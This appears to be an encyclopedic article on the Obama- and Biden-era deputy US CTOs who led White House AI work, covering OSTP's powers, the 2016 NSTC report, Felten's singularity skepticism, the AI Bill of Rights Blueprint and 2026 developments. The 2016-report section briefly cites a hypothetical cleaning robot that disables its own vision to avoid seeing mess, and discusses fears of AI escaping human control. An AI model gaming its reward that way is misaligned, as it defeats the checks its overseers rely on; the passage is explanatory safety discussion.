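# Deputy US chief technology officers who led White House work on AI

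## The deputy chief technology officer's job and its place in the White House

A deputy US chief technology officer (deputy CTO) is a White House adviser on technology policy. The post ranks below the US chief technology officer (US CTO) and is part of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. Between 2015 and January 2025, three deputies led White House work on artificial intelligence.

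Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was a deputy CTO for the last year and a half of the Obama administration and ran the initiative that led to the October 2016 government report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence". Alexander Macgillivray, a lawyer and former general counsel of Twitter, was a deputy CTO under Obama from September 2014 to January 2017. He returned under Biden as principal deputy CTO from December 2021 to June 2023 and helped write the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a non-binding white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Deirdre Mulligan, a lawyer and Berkeley professor, joined as deputy CTO for policy in early 2023 and took over from Macgillivray that June. Her best-known AI work concerns the rules for federal agencies' use of AI that followed from President Biden's Executive Order 14110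 of October 2023.

None of the three could issue a regulation, move program money or penalize a company. Their influence came from drafting, convening and advising, and it depended a good deal on who else in the White House wanted the same result.

### OSTP and its neighbors

OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, and its director is in effect the president's science adviser. The 1976 act authorizes the office to lead efforts across agencies on science and technology policies and budgets. Its power to lead is limited because the agencies keep their own appropriations and legal powers.

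The OSTP director also runs the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science and technology policy across executive branch agencies. The 2016 report came out under the NSTC's name, so it gives a position that many offices could accept and is poor evidence of what Felten personally thought. The Blueprint came out under OSTP's name alone, which narrows down who wrote it but doesn't make it Macgillivray's own statement.

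A third body, the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), is specific to AI. It opened in January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, to carry out a national AI strategy that Congress had called for in that year's defense authorization act. According to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*, its job was to coordinate AI research and policymaking across government, industry and academia, and its remit covered research investment, access to computing and data, technical standards and the workforce. An archived White House page places NAIIO within OSTP's technology team, alongside the US chief data scientist.

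The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has leverage over federal agencies that the deputy CTO's office lacks, because OMB assembles the president's budget and issues memoranda that agencies must follow. A deputy CTO who wants agencies to do something therefore has to persuade either OMB or the president.

### Who held which post

Obama promised a federal CTO in the 2008 campaign and appointed three people to the job. The first, Aneesh Chopra, needed a Senate vote in 2009 because he also held an OSTP post that required one. His successors, Todd Park and Megan Smith, took office without a vote. A January 2017 law formalized the position, and Senate confirmation has been the normal practice since. The Senate confirmed Trump's first CTO, Michael Kratsios, in August 2019, and Biden never filled the job.

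| Period | US CTO | Deputies who worked on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | Aneesh Chopra | |
| 2012–2014 | Todd Park | |
| 2014–January 2017 | Megan Smith | Macgillivray (from September 2014), Felten (from mid-2015) |
| 2017–January 2021 | Michael Kratsios (acting until August 2019) | Lynne Parker |
| 2021–January 2025 | Vacant | Parker (to August 2022), Macgillivray (December 2021 to June 2023), Mulligan (from early 2023) |
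| From January 2026 | Ethan Klein | |

There is usually more than one deputy. The White House (2015) announced Felten's appointment on May 11, 2015. FedScoop's *White House names Ed Felten deputy CTO* counted Felten as the fourth deputy under Smith, where Macgillivray was already a deputy. CITP, the Princeton technology policy center that Felten directed, said the full-time term was planned to run from June 1, 2015 to December 31, 2016.

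The deputy CTO for policy is responsible for ensuring that people with technical knowledge have a say in government policy, while "principal deputy CTO" is a rank held by the most senior deputy. The principal deputy would normally be second to the CTO, but led the office when there was no CTO. Macgillivray joined as second-in-command and "effectively ran" the office because Biden had nominated nobody above him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden Artificial Intelligence Aide Departs White House Tech Team* (2023). Mulligan was in the same position. In August 2023, Axios (2023) reported that three deputies worked under Mulligan: Austin Bonner, newly named deputy for policy, Denice Ross and Wade Shen. The National Fair Housing Alliance's speaker biography *Deirdre Mulligan* also describes the principal deputy as leading OSTP's technology division.

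For four years, the people running the technology team did a CTO's work without the standing of Senate confirmation. It is hard to say how much this hindered them. Macgillivray did have a second title, deputy assistant to the president, according to *Alexander Macgillivray*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is the middle of three White House staff ranks, above special assistant and below assistant.

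Lynne Parker, a roboticist from the University of Tennessee, joined OSTP under Trump in 2018, became a deputy CTO and was NAIIO's founding director. She stayed on after Biden's inauguration, which is unusual for someone in a White House policy job. When Macgillivray announced his return on December 21, 2021, the trade outlet MeriTalk quoted him as saying he wanted more people like Parker, then NAIIO's director, and other colleagues he named. MeriTalk later reported that Parker left in August 2022 to return to academia. The Blueprint came out about two months after she left.

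Mulligan took Parker's seat as deputy CTO early the next year, at first as principal adviser to NAIIO. Macgillivray's last day was June 8, 2023, by his own account in MeriTalk's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Macgillivray Steps Down*. FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs* gave Mulligan's new title imprecisely as "deputy chief technology officer", which she already was in substance. By August Axios was calling her principal deputy, and Mulligan (2024), in *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, spoke under that title and called Macgillivray her predecessor. The archived White House page lists her as both principal deputy CTO, Macgillivray's former job, and director of NAIIO, one of Parker's.

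### What a deputy can and cannot do

Felten described the work in Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), an interview from a few months after he left. He said everyone in the CTO's office gave policy advice on information technology or innovation. They divided the work by expertise, and sometimes by who had time, but "there were not hard and fast lines on who did what". Most of the staff had come from industry, universities or other agencies for a couple of years.

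Felten spent more time on AI than on anything else, but he had many other duties. He arrived at about the time the government discovered that intruders had taken personnel and security clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management. His work on the response contributed to a national cybersecurity plan, which Obama announced in February 2016. Deputy CTOs in this period were generalists with a specialty, and none had a job devoted solely to AI.

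Felten called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI initiative. He said the role involved public workshops and conferences, briefings for officials in the White House and the agencies, an interagency group to coordinate across government, and then the public reports. These are nearly all of the post's tools. The deputy can also publish a request for information, which invites written comments as a proposed regulation does but doesn't have to lead to a rule, and can advise OMB while it drafts its own instructions to agencies.

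All of these are ways of gathering information or getting people to agree. Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser at OSTP in 2025, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave shortly after leaving, that the office has no formal power. He said it controls no budget and no important choke point in policymaking, and has traditionally been the "little brother" of the National Security Council, which has more staff and authority.

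The office can control the draft of a policy document. The second Trump administration gave OSTP the lead on its AI Action Plan, and Ball personally did the drafting for most of the process. Agencies sent comments, some useful and some contradictory, and whoever controls the draft has to resolve the contradictions. Ball regarded this as simply how documents get written, and as the source of the office's influence. His interviewer recalled that Tom Kalil, second in command at Obama's OSTP, had a similar maxim, "Own the paper," on a whiteboard.

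Ball was never a deputy CTO, and he served a president of a different party than Felten, Macgillivray and Mulligan did. These differences hardly affect his account of the office's formal limits, since the office is the same and he had also sought out former OSTP staff from every administration back to Clinton's second term. His comparisons between administrations deserve more caution because he was judging his own team. He had heard that Biden's OSTP employed about 150 people, compared with 25 or 30 when he left, and argued that the smaller office achieved considerably more.

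OSTP can set a direction for research money that other agencies spend, which slightly qualifies the point that it has no formal power. In October 2014 it announced a halt to federal funding for gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous. In August 2022 it issued guidance to make federally funded research free to read without delay. Agencies took both seriously, but they held the grants and had to put the policies into effect. OSTP has much less influence when the target is a private company, as it often is in AI.

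### From a workshop to a binding rule

All three deputies' offices dealt with the idea that a government agency should test an AI system for accuracy and fairness before using it to help make an important decision about a person. Tracing that idea shows where OSTP's role ends.

The concern came up in the public workshops of 2016, and that year's report recommended that agencies take extra care with such systems, though they could ignore the recommendation. Six years later, the Blueprint addressed the same concern in far more detail, recommending testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, but it was also only advice. The two documents are linked mostly by subject, though Macgillivray also worked in the CTO's office in both periods.

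The Blueprint gained a legal role in October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order instructing the director of OMB to issue guidance with minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Biden named the Blueprint as one of the sources for those practices and directed OMB to coordinate with OSTP in writing the guidance. OMB issued the guidance in a memorandum in March 2024. Agencies had until that December to meet the minimum practices, which included testing and assessing the AI's impact. They had to stop using any system that did not meet them by then, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

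OSTP had helped supply the content and had taken part in the drafting. The president's signature created the duty to write rules, and the OMB director's signature made them binding. After that, compliance was between OMB and the agencies. The memorandum bound only federal agencies, so a bank or hospital using the same software had no new duty under it.

### Who does this work in late 2026

The Senate confirmed Ethan Klein as CTO in December 2025, after the post had been vacant for nearly five years, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO* (2025). Klein, who had been a technology adviser at OSTP for nearly all of Trump's first term, started in January 2026. He is also an associate director of OSTP, whose portfolio includes AI, quantum technology, nuclear energy and biotechnology, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Ethan Klein*.

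Kratsios, who was CTO in Trump's first term, ranks above Klein. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director by 74 to 25 on March 25, 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tech Aide Who Will Lead AI Policy Wins Senate Confirmation*, 2025). He still held the post in November 2026, when Donovan (2026) disputed his views on research funding in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* Parker also returned, in January 2025, as OSTP's principal deputy director.

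OSTP's formal position has not changed much. In an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, printed in the Federal Register (2026) in June, Trump told the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to secure the deployment of frontier models. White House staff, including the president's science and technology assistant, have a consulting role.

The most prominent AI job in the White House now belongs to someone outside OSTP. On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The task force will coordinate the federal effort on AI and report to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are the heads of the Federal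 Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026). Clayton said the group would have 120 days to work out how much responsibility the federal government should take for AI development, and what Congress should do.

The task force is formally weaker than OSTP, which was established by an act of Congress. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. But its leaders run agencies or large programs of their own, which no deputy CTO ever did. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter in mid-October.

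The reporting line has already changed. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described Wiles as the former chief of staff and reported that she had directed the departments' AI work for the previous eight months. On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office temporarily while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, waited for a Senate vote.

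## Ed Felten and the 2016 report on the future of AI

When Felten joined the White House in 2015, people knew him mainly for finding weaknesses in computer systems. While at Princeton, he had testified against Microsoft over its dominance of web browsing, fought the recording industry over digital copyright controls and exposed security problems in voting machines. He had also served as a technology adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. He told Princeton University that he spent less time on cybersecurity at the White House than he had expected.

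He gave three reasons why the administration took up AI. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling it the most important subject they were working on. Researchers were succeeding at tasks, such as image recognition, that had seemed far off 15 or 20 years earlier. And Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others had publicly warned that people might one day build a machine of superhuman intelligence and lose control of their future. The resulting report largely set this last concern aside.

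### Workshops, comments and an interagency group

In May 2016 OSTP announced four public workshops on AI. It ended up co-hosting five.

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
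| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 7 | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington livestream. OSTP also asked for written comments in June and received 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. Felten and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US CTO, released them all in September (Felten and Lyons, 2016).

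Meanwhile the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) had set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Lyons was its executive secretary. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven White House offices. The subcommittee developed *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and a more senior NSTC committee reviewed it and agreed with its contents. John Holdren, the OSTP director, and Megan Smith, the US CTO, signed the cover letter on October 12.

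"Quarterback", Felten's word for his own role, fits this fairly well, though the report's acknowledgments single out no author.

### Regulation, fairness and safety

The NSTC pointed out that AI often goes into products that an agency already regulates, such as cars and aircraft. Its report said the agency should first ask whether its existing rules cover the risk, and then whether they need changing. The agency should count the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds. If a rule would raise costs or slow down useful products, the agency should look for a way to get the same safety with less cost or delay.

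Drones were one of the examples. A rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed widespread non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, at 400 feet or less and within sight of a licensed operator. It banned flights over people. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation came in.

The NSTC did not favor broad regulation of AI as such, and cited a "general consensus" against it among the people who had answered OSTP's request. This is fairly thin support, because the respondents had selected themselves and the reference for the consensus is a summary by Felten and Lyons, who were running the process. Felten's opinion was similar. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly after he left, he said the power of the largest technology companies might lead to "a mild increase in regulation" and that it would be a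 shame to hobble them.

The NSTC argued that a developer without prejudice can still produce a prejudiced system, and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Some online services require real names and use a model to detect false ones. Invented names tend to be fanciful, so the model may learn that a first name which occurs only once in the data is probably false. That rule can work well for the population as a whole, but a small ethnic group with its own first names will also have many that occur only once. The model will flag those names as false, and the people who have them may lose their accounts.

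This is easy to miss, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 accounts. Of these, 900 have false names, all unique. Another 9,000 belong to the majority, whose first names all occur more than once. The last 100 belong to the minority, and 60 of them have unique first names. The rule makes 60 mistakes, so it is 99.4 percent accurate overall but wrong about 60 percent of the minority. This happens because the minority is small, even though nobody singled them out and the data represents the population correctly.

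The NSTC put a lot of weight on testing. Andrew Moore, then Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued in Pittsburgh that developers should list possible bad outcomes and write specialized tests for each. A good average score is not enough. One photo-captioning system did well in accuracy tests but still labeled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. The NSTC asked federal agencies to check their own systems. It also recommended that they review the terms of grants to state and local governments, so that any AI bought with federal money for important decisions about people would come with evidence that it was effective and fair.

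Felten told Princeton Alumni Weekly that administrative law has long held officials to account, and that there is no equivalent yet for algorithms. But he added that the alternative is to leave decisions to people, who are "notoriously prone to bias" themselves.

For systems that act in the physical world, the NSTC looked to established engineering fields. Several workshop speakers had referred to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that uses a housecleaning robot as its running example. If rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot might disable its own vision. It might also try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet. The NSTC thought that people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges could teach AI developers how to verify a design, manage risk and build a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. It said machine learning was then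 as much art as science. The NSTC addressed the resulting recommendation to AI and safety professionals and their societies, and gave no agency a duty to act.

### Watching for General AI

The report defines General AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The NSTC expected it to take decades at least, but still wanted some warning. Officials asked researchers at the workshops what to look out for, and got three kinds of answer:

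- **Broader tasks.** A single system handles a wider range of loosely defined work. The example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- **Unified methods.** One technique does what previously took several separate ones.
- **Specific technical problems.** The most common example was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

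In Recommendation 10, the NSTC asked the subcommittee to monitor progress toward such milestones and report regularly to senior officials. It also asked the government to watch for the same milestones in other countries (Recommendation 11) and asked industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones companies expected to reach soon (Recommendation 12). Industry's reporting was voluntary, and the NSTC noted that competition could make commercial labs more secretive.

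General-purpose language models have since gone far beyond the translation example. One model can now translate between many languages, write Russian poetry and program a computer, which is much of what the researchers meant by unifying separate methods. The recommendations did not cover what the government should do at that point, apart from reporting that it had been reached.

### "Little impact on current policy"

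The NSTC committee that reviewed the report also assessed superintelligence. It described the possibility that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than people. It concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee's reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether the fears were right or wrong: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It also argued that working on the existing problems would build the capacity to deal with more extreme ones later.

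This argument is attractive because people who disagree about the distant future can still agree on what to do next. But it only works if the same policies are useful whoever turns out to be right. In 2016 that was roughly true, because well-tested software is worth having either way and no existing system was capable enough for a limit on capabilities to matter much. Even then, someone who took the danger seriously would probably have wanted much more money for long-term research and a legal requirement for companies to report milestones.

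The policies clearly diverge over proposals to slow AI down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for slowing the pace of research to delay superintelligence until 2040 and give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This could be among the most valuable things a government could do if the fears are justified, but otherwise it gives up years of medical and economic progress for very little. Giving a government the power to block the training of a powerful model has the same problem.

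An open letter in October 2025 called for a ban that would last until superintelligence is reliably safe and controllable (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). An official would probably have to decide how seriously to take the danger before taking a position on any of these proposals, and the NSTC had hoped to avoid that question.

The NSTC limited its claim to current and near-to-medium-term policy, and ten years is a reasonable length for the medium term. But it did not indicate when the claim would stop being true, which it could have done using the milestones.

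The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton colleague of Felten's, and Sayash Kapoor hold the closest position today to the NSTC's. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* calls their approach the "Princeton School". Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to address specific threats, for example by regulating the labs that synthesize viruses or keeping power plants off the internet, rather than limit what models can do. But they openly doubt that AI systems will have the ability or the motivation to gain power in the physical world, while the NSTC had tried to reach a similar policy without taking a side on that question.

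### Felten's "Singularity Skepticism"

In January 2018, after returning to Princeton, Felten began a series of blog posts on the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will at some point explode and change human life beyond recognition. He described himself as a skeptic.

In the first post, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten took the word in its mathematical sense, which requires growth to become infinite at some definite time. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and added that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", disagreed in the comments. He wrote that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen, from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Christiano accepted that this must stop eventually, but argued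 that if the economy still had room to grow at 10 or 100 percent a year, most people would count that as a singularity.

Felten's second post on the Princeton CITP blog was about ordinary exponential growth. He pointed out that computing power had increased about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence, because it gets progressively harder to turn more computing into things that people value. His main evidence was a graph of computer chess players' Elo ratings from the 1980s onward. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the game points. Over more than 30 years, computing power and the quality of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line.

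Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like this too. In the simplest version of the intelligence explosion, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to its intelligence:

dI/dt = kI

Intelligence then keeps doubling at regular intervals. If machine design has the same diminishing returns as chess, the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = k log I

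Each doubling of intelligence now adds a fixed amount to the rate of improvement instead of doubling it. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. For example, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 between T = 100 and T = 200.

He found it "very plausible" from his study of complexity theory that machine design works this way, but he didn't claim to know it. He thought that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof.

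Readers objected to the Elo scale because exponentiating every rating produces a second scale that makes identical predictions about who will win, and on that scale the same progress is exponential. Felten agreed in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), but argued that Elo was the natural choice. Chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart. One commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that we only have a ranking of players from worse to better, so any number we put on the gaps is arbitrary and the shape of its growth proves nothing. Felten, whose argument had relied heavily on the chess graph, conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", though he thought that other tasks, such as image recognition, have a clear natural measure in their error rate.

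The graph is also limited because people designed the chess programs and the faster chips, and none of the programs was designing its own successor. It is evidence of how much extra effort improves play in one game. Chess has a ceiling, and nobody knows of a similar one for designing machines. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, compared with perhaps 3500 for AlphaZero, then DeepMind's new chess program, and he predicted that ratings would level off within a few years. The best programs now play so accurately that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions to avoid constant draws.

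Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* considers tasks measured by error rate. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, the average decision at error rate e is worth R − (R − W)e. AI adds nothing while it makes more mistakes than people do. Once it becomes better than people, its value rises quickly, then flattens out as e approaches zero. AI therefore raises the value of each task in roughly one step, which Felten did not see as an explosion.

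One reader asked whether such a sudden step was itself a sort of singularity, given how easily researchers were already adapting the technology to new problems. This is probably the most serious objection to Felten's argument. His model covers one task at a time, and he had in mind separate AI systems for separate tasks, so the steps would come at different times. A single release of a general-purpose AI model can overtake people at many tasks at once.

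In a lecture in Toronto that February, he proposed the word "multiplicity" as an alternative to singularity. According to Yau (2018), in *Princeton's Prof. Edward Felten gave the 2018 Grafstein Lecture*, he said AI would surpass people at different things at different times, "over the course of decades". He wanted more attention to fairness, workers and the safety of automated systems, and less to the idea that AI would kill or enslave us. On priorities, at least, Felten personally agreed with the 2016 report.

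Philosophers have continued the debate. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also concluded that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improving AI could quickly gain capabilities that matter for safety. If so, Felten could be right about the explosion and governments could still have very little time to react.

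### The forecast ten years later

In the report's cover letter, the NSTC called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to that of humans in the next 20 years. In the report itself, it put General AI at least decades away and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. But expert estimates in a footnote ranged from 2030 to centuries from now, and the NSTC also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. It warned that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip.

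The 20 years run until October 2036, so the forecast could still prove right, but it looks much less safe than it did. In 2016, many researchers thought General AI might arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project now wants to hold back superintelligence, which is more advanced, until that same year, and its proposal would have little point unless its researchers expected superintelligence sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less worried about sudden change. According to Understanding AI, they see generality as a ladder and consider a fast takeoff very unlikely.

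Measurements of AI progress have run into the same problem as Felten's chess graph. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability, which has risen in a nearly straight line. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take a person, and that length has grown exponentially. Both measures show models improving steadily, and much of the difference in shape comes from the choice of scale. AI in general has no equivalent of the chess federation to say which scale is the natural one.

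## Alexander Macgillivray and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Macgillivray came to AI policy from the legal departments of large internet companies. He was deputy general counsel at Google for six years, then general counsel and head of public policy at Twitter from 2009 to 2013. He also wrote code, according to *Deputy Chief Technology Officer of the United States Alex Macgillivray Confirmed* (2015), a notice from the federal Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB). Obama named him deputy CTO in September 2014, and Primack reported in *Obama makes it official* (2014) that Macgillivray would succeed Nicole Wong.

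Between his two terms at the White House, Macgillivray co-founded a professional association for trust and safety staff (the people who deal with abuse on online services) and worked on Biden's transition team, according to the IAPP profile.

### Who wrote the Blueprint

Work on the Blueprint had begun before Macgillivray returned in December 2021. Alondra Nelson, OSTP's deputy director for science and society, had set out the plan in an op-ed that October. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked at OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022 and helped write the Blueprint, gave this account in an interview a week after it was released (Hendrix, 2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*).

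Nelson signed the announcement on October 4, 2022, with Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who was OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy, and Ami Fields-Meyer, chief of staff of Nelson's division. "We led a year-long process to develop this framework," they wrote. Macgillivray did not sign, and he is not among the four OSTP officials who opened the six public panels listed in the Blueprint's appendix. *A Conversation with Dr. Alondra Nelson on AI and Democracy* (Hendrix, 2025) credits Nelson with leading the Blueprint's development.

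The best evidence of Macgillivray's role is a speech he gave in March 2023 at State of the Net, a technology policy conference. In the text the White House published, he said that his office and Nelson's division "led the development" of the Blueprint. He was describing his own office's work, though he shared the credit. Bloomberg Law reported that he helped write the document, and MeriTalk reported that he led much of OSTP's work on AI, including the Blueprint.

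Macgillivray was probably one of the senior officials responsible for the Blueprint, and his staff probably worked on it. None of these accounts links him to a particular passage or decision, and the idea was probably not his, since the project was already running when he arrived.

### Which systems it covers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is 73 pages long. It begins with five short principles, followed by a much longer technical companion with examples and practical steps.

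The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covers automated systems that have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. Almost any software that makes or aids a decision counts as automated. The main exclusion is passive infrastructure, such as web hosting and data storage. Whether a system is covered therefore depends almost entirely on its potential impact. A spreadsheet that decides who gets housing aid is covered, however simple it is, but a sophisticated model that recommends films probably isn't.

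OSTP chose not to define AI. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that people call logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, AI when they want to sell it and something else when they would rather not discuss it. Alex Engler, who studied algorithms at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, added in the same interview that many of the models behind mortgage and car loan approvals are quite simple but still enormously consequential. Without a definition, companies can't escape the Blueprint by arguing that their products aren't AI, but OSTP also set no threshold for a "meaningful" impact, so they can still argue that their products don't have one.

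### The five principles applied to home care

A state might use software to decide how many hours of home care a disabled woman can have, and the software might give her 15 hours a week when she needs 40 to survive. Harlan Yu, the director of Upturn, a group that works on technology and civil rights, used these numbers in a panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). The Blueprint would cover this software because health care and government benefits are both on OSTP's list.

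For **safe and effective systems**, the state would consult disabled people and care experts before introducing the software, then test it in conditions close to real use. If nurses decide the hours now, the software has to do at least as well as they do, at launch and for as long as the state uses it. The state has to be open to abandoning the software based on the tests. Later, it would check whether the predictions were right, not just whether its staff agreed with them.

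**Algorithmic discrimination protections** would mean comparing the results by race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics, and looking for data that act as proxies for them. Discrimination can also come from what the software predicts. OSTP describes a widely used health care algorithm that estimated patients' needs from the cost of their past care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who generally had less access to care and so had cost less than equally ill white patients. Home care software trained on past spending could easily repeat this mistake. A state that found such a disparity would document it, try other models or data, and reconsider the system if that didn't help enough.

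**Data privacy** would limit the state to information strictly necessary for deciding on her care. She could see and correct her data, and the state could not sell it. OSTP classes health data as "sensitive", so using it in a way that might lead to her losing care would also require an ethical review. One of OSTP's cautionary examples is a breathing machine for sleep apnea that, without patients' knowledge, sends usage data to their insurers, which may then refuse to pay for the machine.

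**Notice and explanation** would require the state to tell her that it uses software, who designed the software and who is responsible for it. The state would also have to explain the 15 hours when it announces them or soon afterward. For decisions with consequences this serious, OSTP recommends only fully transparent models, whose behavior people can explain in advance. Taken literally, this recommendation would rule out large language models and much other modern machine learning. OSTP had a similar case in mind, in which a lawyer for an older client who had lost home care could not find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm.

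**Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback** would let her opt out where appropriate and appeal to a trained person, if possible before she lost any care. If the reviewer decided on 40 hours, the state would have to correct its records throughout the system and undo the effects of the earlier decision. OSTP describes a patient who went without pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her history with her dog's. She found the explanation, but the doctors were afraid to override the system.

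On the Brookings panel, Jerome Greco, who supervises digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, doubted that a human reviewer solves much. He argued that a judge who follows a computer's sentencing advice is safe from blame even if the result is terrible, while one who overrides it is blamed if things go wrong. OSTP recommends training and oversight for reviewers, but neither removes the incentive to agree with the machine.

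### The legal disclaimer and the police

The Blueprint gives the woman no grounds to sue. In the disclaimer, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy states that the document is non-binding, "does not constitute U.S. government policy", creates no enforceable legal right and does not change how existing law should be interpreted. She would have to rely on existing benefits or disability law.

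The disclaimer also says that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence. For example, police may have to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. That passage is hard to reconcile with OSTP's own appendix, which lists predictive policing, license plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems that the principles should cover. In practice, a police department, like everyone else, could treat the principles as good advice and ignore them whenever they got in the way.

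Yu said the apparent carve-out left him "extremely troubled" because people most need protection in these areas, though he recognized that politics probably required it. Greco called it the most disappointing part of the document and explained how it affects his clients. Police run a photo through facial recognition and put the match in a photo lineup, where a witness picks it out. Prosecutors then present the identification in court without mentioning the software, so the defense gets no hearing on the software's accuracy. Greco suspected that OSTP had wanted to avoid a backlash from agencies that would have ignored the principles anyway, but he thought an explicit exemption would embolden them.

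Friedler, who was on the panel for OSTP, did not respond, and the moderator moved on to privacy. Venkatasubramanian had come closer to conceding the point in October, when he told Hendrix that there were many known concerns about investigative tools and very little governance. He also said that OSTP had taken time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with the text, which may explain the disclaimer.

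### Enforcement

The other main complaint was that nobody would enforce the principles. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* argued that this leaves companies to regulate themselves, even though they generally profit from keeping their systems opaque, and that legislation might be the only way to enforce the rights.

Venkatasubramanian answered that OSTP cannot make laws or regulations. He said its staff could not even talk to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers present, and that if they had held out for binding rules, the document might never have appeared. This defends the contents well but the title less well. Engler, who broadly supported the Blueprint, thought calling a large advisory document a bill of rights was probably a communications error. Venkatasubramanian replied that there "may have" been one or two discussions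 about that.

Friedler argued at Brookings that the aim was to prevent harm before anyone had to sue. She said software engineers already routinely test and monitor their systems, and OSTP wanted companies to add less common practices, such as testing for disparities between groups. She also thought trustworthy AI could become a competitive advantage. That seems plausible when the system might harm the customer, but less so in hiring, where the employer buys the software and the rejected applicant has no say.

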